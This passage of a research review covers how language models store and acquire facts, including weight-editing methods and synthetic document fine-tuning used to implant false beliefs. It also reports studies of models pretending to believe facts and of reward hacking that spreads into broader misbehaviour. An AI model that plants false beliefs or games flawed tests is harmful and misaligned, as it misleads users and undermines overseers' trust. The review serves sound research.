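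The remedy was less convincing elsewhere. On Open Entity the gap was only 0.4 points, smaller than the variation between runs. On TACRED it was 5.5 points, but the scores with random concepts varied so much that the difference is hard to interpret. In a trial on TACRED examples, ChatGPT was 88 per cent accurate both without triples and with ordinary Wikidata triples, and 92 per cent accurate with concepts, but the trial did not test random concepts. In all these tests, the concepts were part of the input, so they helped the model interpret a sentence but added no new facts to its weights.

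Fu and colleagues changed only what the models received during fine-tuning and testing. ERNIE had already been pretrained with the correct graph, so the experiment cannot show that pretraining on a graph is useless, and they acknowledge that it has sometimes worked. They also used the same kind of content in fine-tuning and testing, so models trained on random facts could learn to ignore them. Training a model on matching facts and replacing them only during testing would show whether it relies on them.

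### Results on current generative models

ERNIE, K-BERT and K-Adapter date from a period when researchers mostly fine-tuned small models to classify text. Newer systems often leave the graph outside the model and search it when a question arrives, but facts can still be hard to change. According to *Position*, a review of the field (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one such system took 281 minutes to build a graph from a million tokens of text, and most systems have to rebuild the whole graph after even a small update.

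Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, noticed that models tend to know similar amounts about entities that are close together in a graph. They used this to predict which parts of a graph a model knew poorly, and chose training triples from those parts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 4,000 triples from each of five graphs. They then turned other triples from the same graphs into statements and asked the models whether each one was true.

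On average, the models accepted 49.9 per cent of these statements before training, 60.5 per cent after training on randomly chosen triples, and 67.7 per cent after training on triples from the poorly known areas. The tested triples were not in the training data, so the models cannot have memorised them from it. They may have become better at recalling related facts, or at inferring them.

But a model could also have improved its score just by answering "True" more often, because every statement came from the graph and so counted as true. A set of false statements would have revealed this. Training a copy of each model on triples with their objects randomly swapped would have shown whether the content of the training facts mattered.

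Sahu and colleagues compared only ways of choosing true triples, so their "random" condition still used true facts, unlike Fu's control, which scrambled them. They also did not compare triples with ordinary text containing the same facts, a comparison Moiseev and colleagues had made with T5. Tests of KBLaM with invented facts show that a current model can use injected content, but that content stays outside the model's weights. These experiments therefore do not establish whether Fu's finding applies to current generative models trained on triples, or whether such models learn a fact better from a triple or from a sentence.

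## Writing chosen facts into a trained model

Developers sometimes want to change a trained model's answers about one subject. They can calculate a change to a few of its weights, or train it on many generated documents in which the new fact is true. Experiments on both methods mostly use falsehoods, because if a model's answers place the Space Needle in Paris, that can only have come from the edit. The new fact usually has to replace an old one, which makes the task harder than training a model on facts about invented people.

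### Editing a matrix directly

Meng and colleagues changed where a model places the Space Needle using ROME (rank-one model editing), which alters one matrix, W, in one feed-forward layer. The layer expands a token's representation into a longer list of activations, k, multiplies k by W, and adds the result to the representation. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. They chose the layer using causal tracing, though researchers dispute whether tracing shows where a fact is stored.

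1. The key k* is the average of the activations at the last token of "Space Needle", taken over prompts with different openings.
2. The new value v* is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. Gradient descent finds it, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. The edit then changes W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

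The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Ŵ is the edited matrix. C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, so it describes which directions ordinary keys point in. Λ is a column of numbers proportional to the gap between the desired output and the current one, and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a row. The product of a column and a row is a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

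With k* as input, the edited matrix gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap, and C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many keys share. If the fraction is 0.1 for another landmark, the edit adds a tenth of the Space Needle's correction to that landmark's output. Kaplan and colleagues' account of interference in fine-tuning has the same form, but without this weighting.

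MEMIT, a 2023 successor from much of the same team, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It gives up the exact requirement for each new fact and minimises the combined error on new and old keys. In each layer the change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the corrections the layer must make for them, and C₀ is C multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old keys count. For a single fact, this is ROME's update made smaller so that the layer's outputs for the old keys change less.

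AlphaEdit, published by Fang and colleagues in 2025, protects old facts more strictly. It multiplies the change by a matrix P that removes the directions used by a sample of old keys, K₀. Since PK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the outputs for those keys stay the same however large the edit is. In practice the protection is approximate, because real keys use almost every direction a little and the method has to treat the least used ones as free.

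### Why an edit can leave its consequences untouched

All three methods set the output for chosen keys, but the consequences of a new fact usually have different keys. When someone asks about Seattle's iconic landmark, the model looks up attributes at "Seattle", where the edit to "Space Needle" has hardly changed what is stored. None of the methods calculates what else would be true if the tower stood in Paris. AlphaEdit's protection may make this worse, since the facts it preserves can include old ones that contradict the new one.

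In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit for claims more complicated than a landmark's location and found that the key also depends on the wording. The activations at the end of a phrase carry information about the whole sentence up to that point, so a long phrase ties the new value to that sentence, while a short one, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", doesn't identify the amendment.

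In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights protections from the state constitution. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat the amendment as having passed. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The version edited with AlphaEdit answered that voters had defeated the amendment, but a version trained on documents answered that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent and triggered a six-week abortion ban.

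### Training on documents in which the fact is true

That second version came from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact was true, including the fact's background and implications. A language model then proposed document types, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised them once.

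The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They used the usual next-token loss, although the model had already been through post-training. Each generated document began with a fixed marker that did not count towards the loss. Without the marker and the web text, the model tended to bring up the new fact in conversations about other things.

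Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one per model, at four levels of plausibility. A model's cutoff is the date its training data ends.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
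| Event after the cutoff | 5 | Assad's government crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024 |

SDF was compared with prompting and with AlphaEdit. The prompt was the most effective of 20 system prompts that Claude had written to make the fact convincing. For AlphaEdit, the description was broken into single-sentence edits. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed for short links between a subject and an object, but increasing the number of edits didn't consistently help.

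### How deep the implanted facts go

Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They measure it by how widely the model applies the fact, how well the fact survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally as true. In most of the behavioural tests, another language model judged whether each response matched the false version or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous responses.

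The tests of generality checked whether models would use an implanted fact when they weren't asked for it directly. For one egregious fact, that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the models had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Prompting and SDF both led models to use the implanted facts in most such cases, although less often for egregious facts in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit largely failed, often changing one aspect of a fact without producing a consistent account of the rest.

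Inference explains only part of SDF's advantage here. The descriptions used to generate the documents spelled out implications of each fact, so a model may have read some of the consequences it later produced. But some effects extended well beyond the fact itself. For example, belief in a different law of gravity changed one model's estimate of the chance of finding exoplanets.

False beliefs instilled by SDF withstood challenges better than those instilled by prompting. When the researchers warned models that they had been trained on something false, belief fell substantially in the prompted models and only slightly in the SDF models. The prompted models also often gave way in a debate against another language model, while the SDF models mostly held their position and sometimes argued back. Qwen3-32B, trained on six of the facts, wrote up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering, but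 none of the methods used to prolong this reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. The model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

Contradictory evidence in the prompt was more effective, and belief dropped sharply when a simulated web search returned the true account. However, a search that returned the false account also changed the original model's answers, so this test mainly measures how strongly text in the prompt influences models.

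#### Facts that contradict basic science

SDF was least reliable with egregiously false facts. A model trained to believe in an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When models saw the full true and false descriptions of such facts side by side, neither prompting nor SDF reliably made them choose the false one.

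The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted much of the difference between facts, with an r² near 0.6 for most measures. Belief in plausible facts usually appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while egregious facts continued to benefit from more. This is probably because a huge amount of pretraining text supports basic science, and 20 million tokens can outweigh that text in only some contexts.

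The results for events after the cutoff need careful interpretation for the opposite reason. The real events were often surprising, so the unedited model already tended to favour the false versions. The published list of false events also includes one that really happened, the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025.

#### What the internal tests found

For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. It classified most false statements as true and the original facts as false, except where the implanted facts were the most egregiously false. But it did so after prompting as well as after SDF. Since prompted models so easily stop affirming the implanted facts, passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting change in what a model has stored.

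In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 facts they had not implanted for comparison. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe missed all of the after-cutoff falsehoods implanted by SDF and three of the five from before the cutoff, but it identified most of the less plausible ones.

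Even a successful detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the inserted fact. The probe relied partly on internal features linked to whether something is normal or expected, and the generated documents used words for surprise far more often than web text does, so the probe may have been detecting how the documents were written.

### Does belief depth measure belief?

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the chosen fact. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, showed this for four earlier tests that used direct questions. When told to pretend that honey spoils quickly, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100 per cent on all four without any further training.

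Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction, and their wider set of tests distinguished the pretending model from the SDF models. The pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when it had to scrutinise its reasoning. It also dropped many subtle falsehoods and false past events when repeating them would cause harm, whereas the SDF models kept them. Simple role-play is therefore an unlikely explanation for the SDF models' behaviour on those facts.

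The LessWrong post reports a harm test with a less favourable result for SDF. After training on 10,000 documents that described bleach as an effective sports drink, the model rarely endorsed it to users who planned to drink it. Instructing the model to pretend produced the highest score, 20 per cent. This counts only slightly against SDF, because the model had not learned the claim well enough to repeat it reliably even when asked directly.

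Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that a model can also be trained to pretend a fact is true without coming to believe it. They began every document with a warning that the text was synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false. Models still absorbed all but the egregious facts. When the researchers instead trained a model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the fact was true, the belief disappeared once they removed the instruction. What a model learns from a false statement therefore seems to depend less on whether the text admits the falsehood than on whether the model is pretending when it makes the statement.

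Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, repeated much of the comparison with Qwen3-8B and 25 new false facts, using 10,000 documents for each. Beliefs produced by SDF again withstood challenge better than those produced by prompting. For the internal test, they translated the model's internal states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when an SDF model processed false facts outside its training, but rarely for the fact it had been trained on. This supports the earlier probe results with a different method.

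Sutradhar and Roger also tried to avoid training a separate model for each fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, putting each document's fact in the prompt before it, so that the model would learn to accept any fact given there. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the share of answers that followed the supplied fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 per cent to 86 per cent with 10,000 training facts. Reinforcement learning that penalised citing the prompt raised scores on several other tests. But a belief score is much less informative once a model has been trained to improve it, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reinforcement learning may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt.

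#### A belief that later training did not follow

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. It tested how an implanted belief affects what a model learns next, using the case of reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this broader misbehavior.

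Jose and Stastny tried to put the same message into the weights by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. By the usual measures this worked, since the model expressed the new view in related tasks and defended it when challenged. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding problems with flawed tests, and it learned to reward hack.

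If the model had really believed hacking was acceptable, this should have done little further harm. Instead, its combined misbehaviour score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without training on the documents. In models without the documents, the instruction in the prompt prevented most of the harm.

Documents could influence later training when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny trained another model on 19,000 documents that described reward-hacking models as judging actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, this model gave significantly more consequence-based answers to ethical questions, whereas learning to hack had not changed the original model's answers in this way. They conclude that SDF adds associations more easily than it overrides existing ones, which is consistent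 with the difficulty of implanting egregious facts. Their evidence comes from one model and one set of coding problems, and the belief was a judgement about conduct, not a fact like the result of a vote.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a narrower effect than Slocum's, even without later training. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude in answers to closely related questions, but not its behaviour in practical tasks. This study also tested attitudes, so it doesn't directly contradict the results for false facts. Still, current measures of belief depth describe a model's present behaviour, and a high score doesn't guarantee that later training will build on the belief.

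### Learning from a small collection of texts

The same approach can teach a model true information from a small collection, such as a company's files or recent news. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and asked 468 questions about them. Their model was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose pretraining data ended in 2022.

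Continued training on the articles alone improved results only modestly. Adding rewritten versions helped much more, especially when the rewriting instructions varied. One set of instructions asked for a simple version, an encyclopaedic one, a dense one, and questions with answers. Llama 2 could write useful versions itself, so the benefit did not depend on knowledge from a stronger model. Each added version also increased the number of training steps, which may explain part of the gain.

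Slocum and colleagues removed that complication by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing only their variety. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for tasks and indirect consequences. Lee and colleagues found a similar advantage for textbook and blog versions over paraphrases. Repetition did the least harm when the fact was plausible. For an egregious claim about programming, belief was 80 per cent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 per cent after training on 2,000 documents repeated for the same number of steps.

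EntiGraph, a 2024 method, produces variety systematically. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes new passages about how pairs or larger groups of them relate in that document. Twenty entities give 190 pairs, and each pair can lead to a different passage. The graph only guides the writing, and the model being taught trains on ordinary text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that the method was designed this way because standard continued pretraining doesn't work well on small collections. Abonizio and colleagues report that EntiGraph outperformed both standard continued pretraining and simple paraphrasing, and still helped when the model could consult the original documents.

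Training on more generated text also gives a model more opportunity to forget what it already knew. *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of generating such text, reports that scores on four general benchmarks largely held after training on 11 million tokens but fell after training on 455 million. The two runs used different source texts, so the amount of text may not be the only cause. A standard remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original pretraining data into the new material. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, finds that this simple method often works well. *SPA* left out replay to keep its comparison clean, so a developer who uses replay may see less forgetting.

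General benchmarks can miss more specific damage. Sutradhar and Roger found that after SDF on a single false fact, models were worse than the original at telling real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River. The model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept most of this ability. Yet all of these models did about as well as the original on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic.

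## Separating the routes by controlled experiments and information measures

A higher score after tuning can come from newly stored facts or from better access to facts the model had already stored. To find out which, researchers control what text a model sees and when, or look for the training text that led to a given answer.

### Facts that earlier training did not contain

Invented facts give the cleanest test because the model can't have learned them in earlier training. One example is the employer of James Frida Zhu, a fictional person created by Zucchet and colleagues. The model can still guess correctly, so its score has to beat chance.

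Real events from after a model's training cutoff are more natural but less clean. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff of the Llama 3 8B base model. They wrote a direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus). They then gave the events to the base model, and to a version already tuned on older reasoning questions, in three ways. The table shows how many of the 100 questions each model answered correctly:

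| How the model received the events | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Tuned, direct | Tuned, two-step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Continued pretraining | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on the direct questions | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| In the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The first row is a reason for caution about cutoffs. The tuned model answered 32 direct questions correctly before it was given any of the events, even though its tuning data contained nothing from after the cutoff. Either some of the events were in the pretraining data, or a model could guess some of the answers, such as Miley Cyrus.

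Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model learn and use new knowledge. The gains over the first row support this for events in the prompt, where the tuned model answered 54 and 44 more questions correctly and the base model 41 and 22 more. They give much less support for fine-tuning, where the base model gained 57 direct questions and the tuned model 49, so most of the tuned model's lead existed before it learned anything new.

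Giving a model the same facts at different stages ensures that no route gets easier facts. But the format often changes along with the route. Here, fine-tuning used the direct questions, while continued pretraining used only descriptions of the events. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the format constant when they moved question-answer pairs from after pretraining to during pretraining, so the large difference in accuracy they found is better evidence that timing matters.

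When a model's training data is fully open, researchers can check whether a document is new to the model. Lee and colleagues did this for OLMo-2 with infini-gram, a search engine that finds exact strings in trillions of tokens. A failed search shows that a sentence is missing from the data, but the same fact could still be there in other words.

### Testing only on facts absent from the tuning data

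The opposite design keeps every tested fact out of the tuning data, so tuning cannot have stored those facts and any gain must have another cause. Two questions can ask for the same fact in different words, so removing identical questions isn't enough. Yang and colleagues used embeddings, which represent texts as vectors, to find similar training and test questions. They then used a language model to check whether each pair concerned the same fact.

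This leaves better access, better guessing and clearer answers as possible causes. It also doesn't show whether the model stored the facts in its training questions. A control group trained on random facts, like the one Fu and colleagues used for knowledge graphs, can show whether the content of the training facts mattered.

### Checkpoints, and training without the evidence

Open checkpoints show when an answer first appeared. If the Olmo 3 base model can already name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, post-training did not introduce that fact. If the base model fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it. Two published checkpoints can also be a whole training stage apart, in which case comparing them does not show which text caused the change.

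Researchers can test how particular text affects a model by leaving it out and training again. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-type model on English Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that supported facts the first had learned. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences with only one of a fact's two names, unless that name was very common. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first among 5 to 60 options in three different wordings.

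Among 3,221 facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The second model failed on 261 facts that the first had known, so it still knew about 400 of the first model's 660, far more than random guessing would give. It also correctly answered about 160 questions that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw" from the text made the model less likely to give it as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

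The 400 surviving facts make it harder to link a fact to particular sentences. The filter may have missed some unusual names, and the model may have inferred some answers from related text. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences between them may be random.

### Tracing an answer to training text

Retraining a large commercial model is too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to trace a finished model's answers to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that searches all the training data of the OLMo models for exact matches with an answer. For OLMo-2 32B, it searches 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text, 34 billion of the selected material used next, and 1.6 billion of post-training data.

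The tool relies on infini-gram's index. Infini-gram takes every position in the training data as the start of a string and sorts all these strings alphabetically. To look up part of an answer, it finds where that part would fall in the list. The string with the longest matching beginning must be next to that place, so one search is enough. OLMoTrace then works as follows:

1. It finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
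2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long and contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation.

When an OLMo model generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a tracing tool found the same words in training documents and linked to many of the original web pages. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes roughly 4.5 seconds.

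Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer, and a missing match does not show that the fact was absent. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but fell far behind another method on passages longer than 15 tokens once the names in the code had changed. Changing a name breaks an exact match in code, just as paraphrasing a sentence does in ordinary text.

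#### Estimating influence

Influence functions aim at causes. They estimate how the model's loss on an answer would change if a training example had been left out, without training the model again. For a training example z and a question with its answer q, the usual formula is

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction of weight change that alters the loss fastest. H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. The influence is large when training on z would move the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on q. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which language models rarely reach. H is also too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it.

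In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied TrackStar, a method of this kind, to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data. They compared it with BM25, a standard search method based on shared words. For 84.5 per cent of the facts, BM25's top ten passages included one that stated the fact, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar.

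The order reversed when the model took one more training step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83. So the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the answer. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. It doesn't mention Shumye's death, but it may strengthen a link between the name Alemayehu and Ethiopia. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models and later in training.

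The extra training step measures influence on the finished model. A passage that taught the fact early in pretraining may then have little effect, because the model already predicts the answer well. Sindlinger and colleagues could check more directly, because their retraining had identified facts that depended on the removed sentences. Even for these facts, at most 26 per cent of the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. With one of the three methods they tested, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one part.

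Results for larger models are also mixed. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used retraining experiments to justify its choice of influence method. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it found supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Influence scores can suggest which texts to remove in a retraining experiment, but they cannot yet replace the experiment.

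### Stages that share data

All these designs are harder to interpret when the same material appears in more than one stage. Olmo 3's developers put instructions into base training, and later stages can reuse pretraining sources. If a fact about Oasis appears both on the web and in an example answer, the model may have learned it from more than one stage. Pretraining may have stored it weakly and tuning may have strengthened it.

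Benchmarks have the same problem, since a post-trained model may do well on a test partly because it was trained on examples for that test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that the post-training data of both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a small open model, included training data for two of their tests: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

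Researchers can reduce the problem with new test questions. Raghavendra and colleagues checked their GSM8K results on GSM1k, a later set of similar problems, and found a similar improvement with more tuning examples. For facts, the best remedy is to add an invented fact to the training data of only one stage. For real facts, estimating how often the fact appears in each stage's data is more useful than naming a stage.

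### Answers that a model holds but never gives

Sampling many answers is a common way to check whether a model had a fact before tuning, but it can miss facts completely. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it had not appeared. They then scored every candidate and measured knowledge as

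K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

They compared external scores with an internal one. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the model judges a proposed answer. The internal score comes from a linear probe of the model's internal state. If the probe gives a significantly higher K than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

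The Volvo B58 is a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine, the B58. When Gemma 2 9B was asked who makes the bus, the candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and ranked "Volvo Buses" last, for a K of 3/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, for a K of 1, even though the model had never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

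On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Failure to find a fact by sampling, which is the basis of SliCK's "Unknown" label, is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. But the researchers included the right answer among the probe's candidates, as in a multiple-choice test, so a link stored only from Volvo Buses to the B58 might have been enough for the probe to pick it. A probe can also rank the right answer first by luck, especially when there are few wrong candidates. The result is good evidence that models store more than they produce, though not that a better prompt could bring all of it out.

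### An invented example

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions before and after tuning, and the number of correct answers rises from 300 to 400.

| | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right before tuning | 280 | 20 |
| Wrong before tuning | 120 | 580 |

The net gain of 100 consists of 120 gains and 20 losses. To explain the gains, the developer takes 100 samples per question from the original model and searches the tuning data. For 90 of the gains, the right answer appeared in the samples. For another 25, it did not appear in the samples but was stated in the tuning data. For the last 5, it was found in neither.

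On the simplest reading, 75 per cent of the gains came from better access, 21 per cent from newly stored facts and 4 per cent from something else, but each figure needs checking.

Some of the 90 could be lucky guesses. If a model guesses evenly among 500 possible answers, 100 attempts will include the right one about 18 per cent of the time, or for about 127 of the 700 questions the model first got wrong. The developer therefore has to show that right answers came up more often than guessing would produce. Tuning may also have repeated some of these 90 facts, which could have strengthened the stored associations as well as access to them.

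The model may have learned the 25 facts from tuning, but some could already have been hidden in its weights. The 5 might be hidden knowledge, lucky guesses, or facts that the tuning data stated in words the search missed. The 20 losses count as factual forgetting, but sampling the tuned model would show whether it can still produce some of those answers. A second tuning run would show how many of the 140 changes were noise.

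### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The same problem affects the debate about how much post-training adds. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. If alignment mainly teaches a model which of the formats it already knows to use with people, a small number of examples should be enough.

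LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent.

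Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for the hypothesis. The result shows that a few examples can teach a model to answer in a way people like, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge, because people can prefer a wrong answer.

Raghavendra and colleagues showed that such preferences can mislead. They tuned one Llama 3 8B model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The mathematics model solved 46.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems and the LIMA model 14.7 per cent, yet GPT-4o chose the LIMA model's answers in 84 per cent of comparisons.

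They also tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance rose roughly as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is performance, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted for each model and task. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. This is strong evidence against the claim that a few examples are always enough. It is weaker evidence that the additional examples taught something new, since more practice could also make existing abilities more reliable.

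Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of alignment directly. They kept all the transformer layers of a Llama 2 base model fixed and trained only the output layer, which turns the final internal state into token probabilities, to match the predictions of the aligned chat version. They counted any gain as superficial because the model still processed the prompt in the same way.

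The new output layer recovered all of the chat model's improvement on safety and toxicity tests. It recovered an average of 78 per cent of the improvement on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and 58 per cent on GSM8K. On one problem, the changed model adopted the chat model's step-by-step style but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial.

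The choice of boundary is debatable. Retrieving a fact stored in the feed-forward layers may require a change in an earlier layer, and the measure would then count better access as deep knowledge. The remaining gap therefore doesn't show that alignment added facts.

Reasoning models differ from base models further into an answer than instruction-tuned models do. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choice of next token at each position in an answer. An instruction-tuned model and its base model disagreed less as the answer went on. Disagreement between a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and much smaller models without reasoning training fell to about 20 per cent of tokens, then rose to about 30. A small reasoning model stayed close to the large one throughout, so size was not the main cause. But many of the differing tokens were words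 such as "wait" and "perhaps", which carry no facts.

### The shortest program that adapts a model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that these disputes persist because nobody has defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. They replace both with the length of a computer program. For a task T, a required score δ and a model with weights θ, they define task complexity as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

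P is a program that can use the model, and its length in bits includes any prompts, training examples or new weights it contains. C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score without the model. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The hypothesis is then that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one. Including δ partly answers Raghavendra's objection, because a short program may reach a good score even when the best possible score needs a much longer one.

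No method can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that worked. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples, and some contained a small set of additional weights. They compressed the prompts and examples with the model itself, so text that the model found predictable took few bits. They did not count standard Python libraries. Their results are upper limits, because a shorter program might exist. The main ones for pretrained models were:

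| Model and task | Score reached | Program length |
|---|---|---:|
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 72.2% | 4,358 bits |
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 78.4% | About 1.2 million bits |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 | 3,992 bits |
| All three models, instruction following | Best score found | Just over 10 million bits |

Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems, so a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, made a very large difference. Much of that program was probably ordinary code, since the script for a prompt-based program took 3,704 bits.

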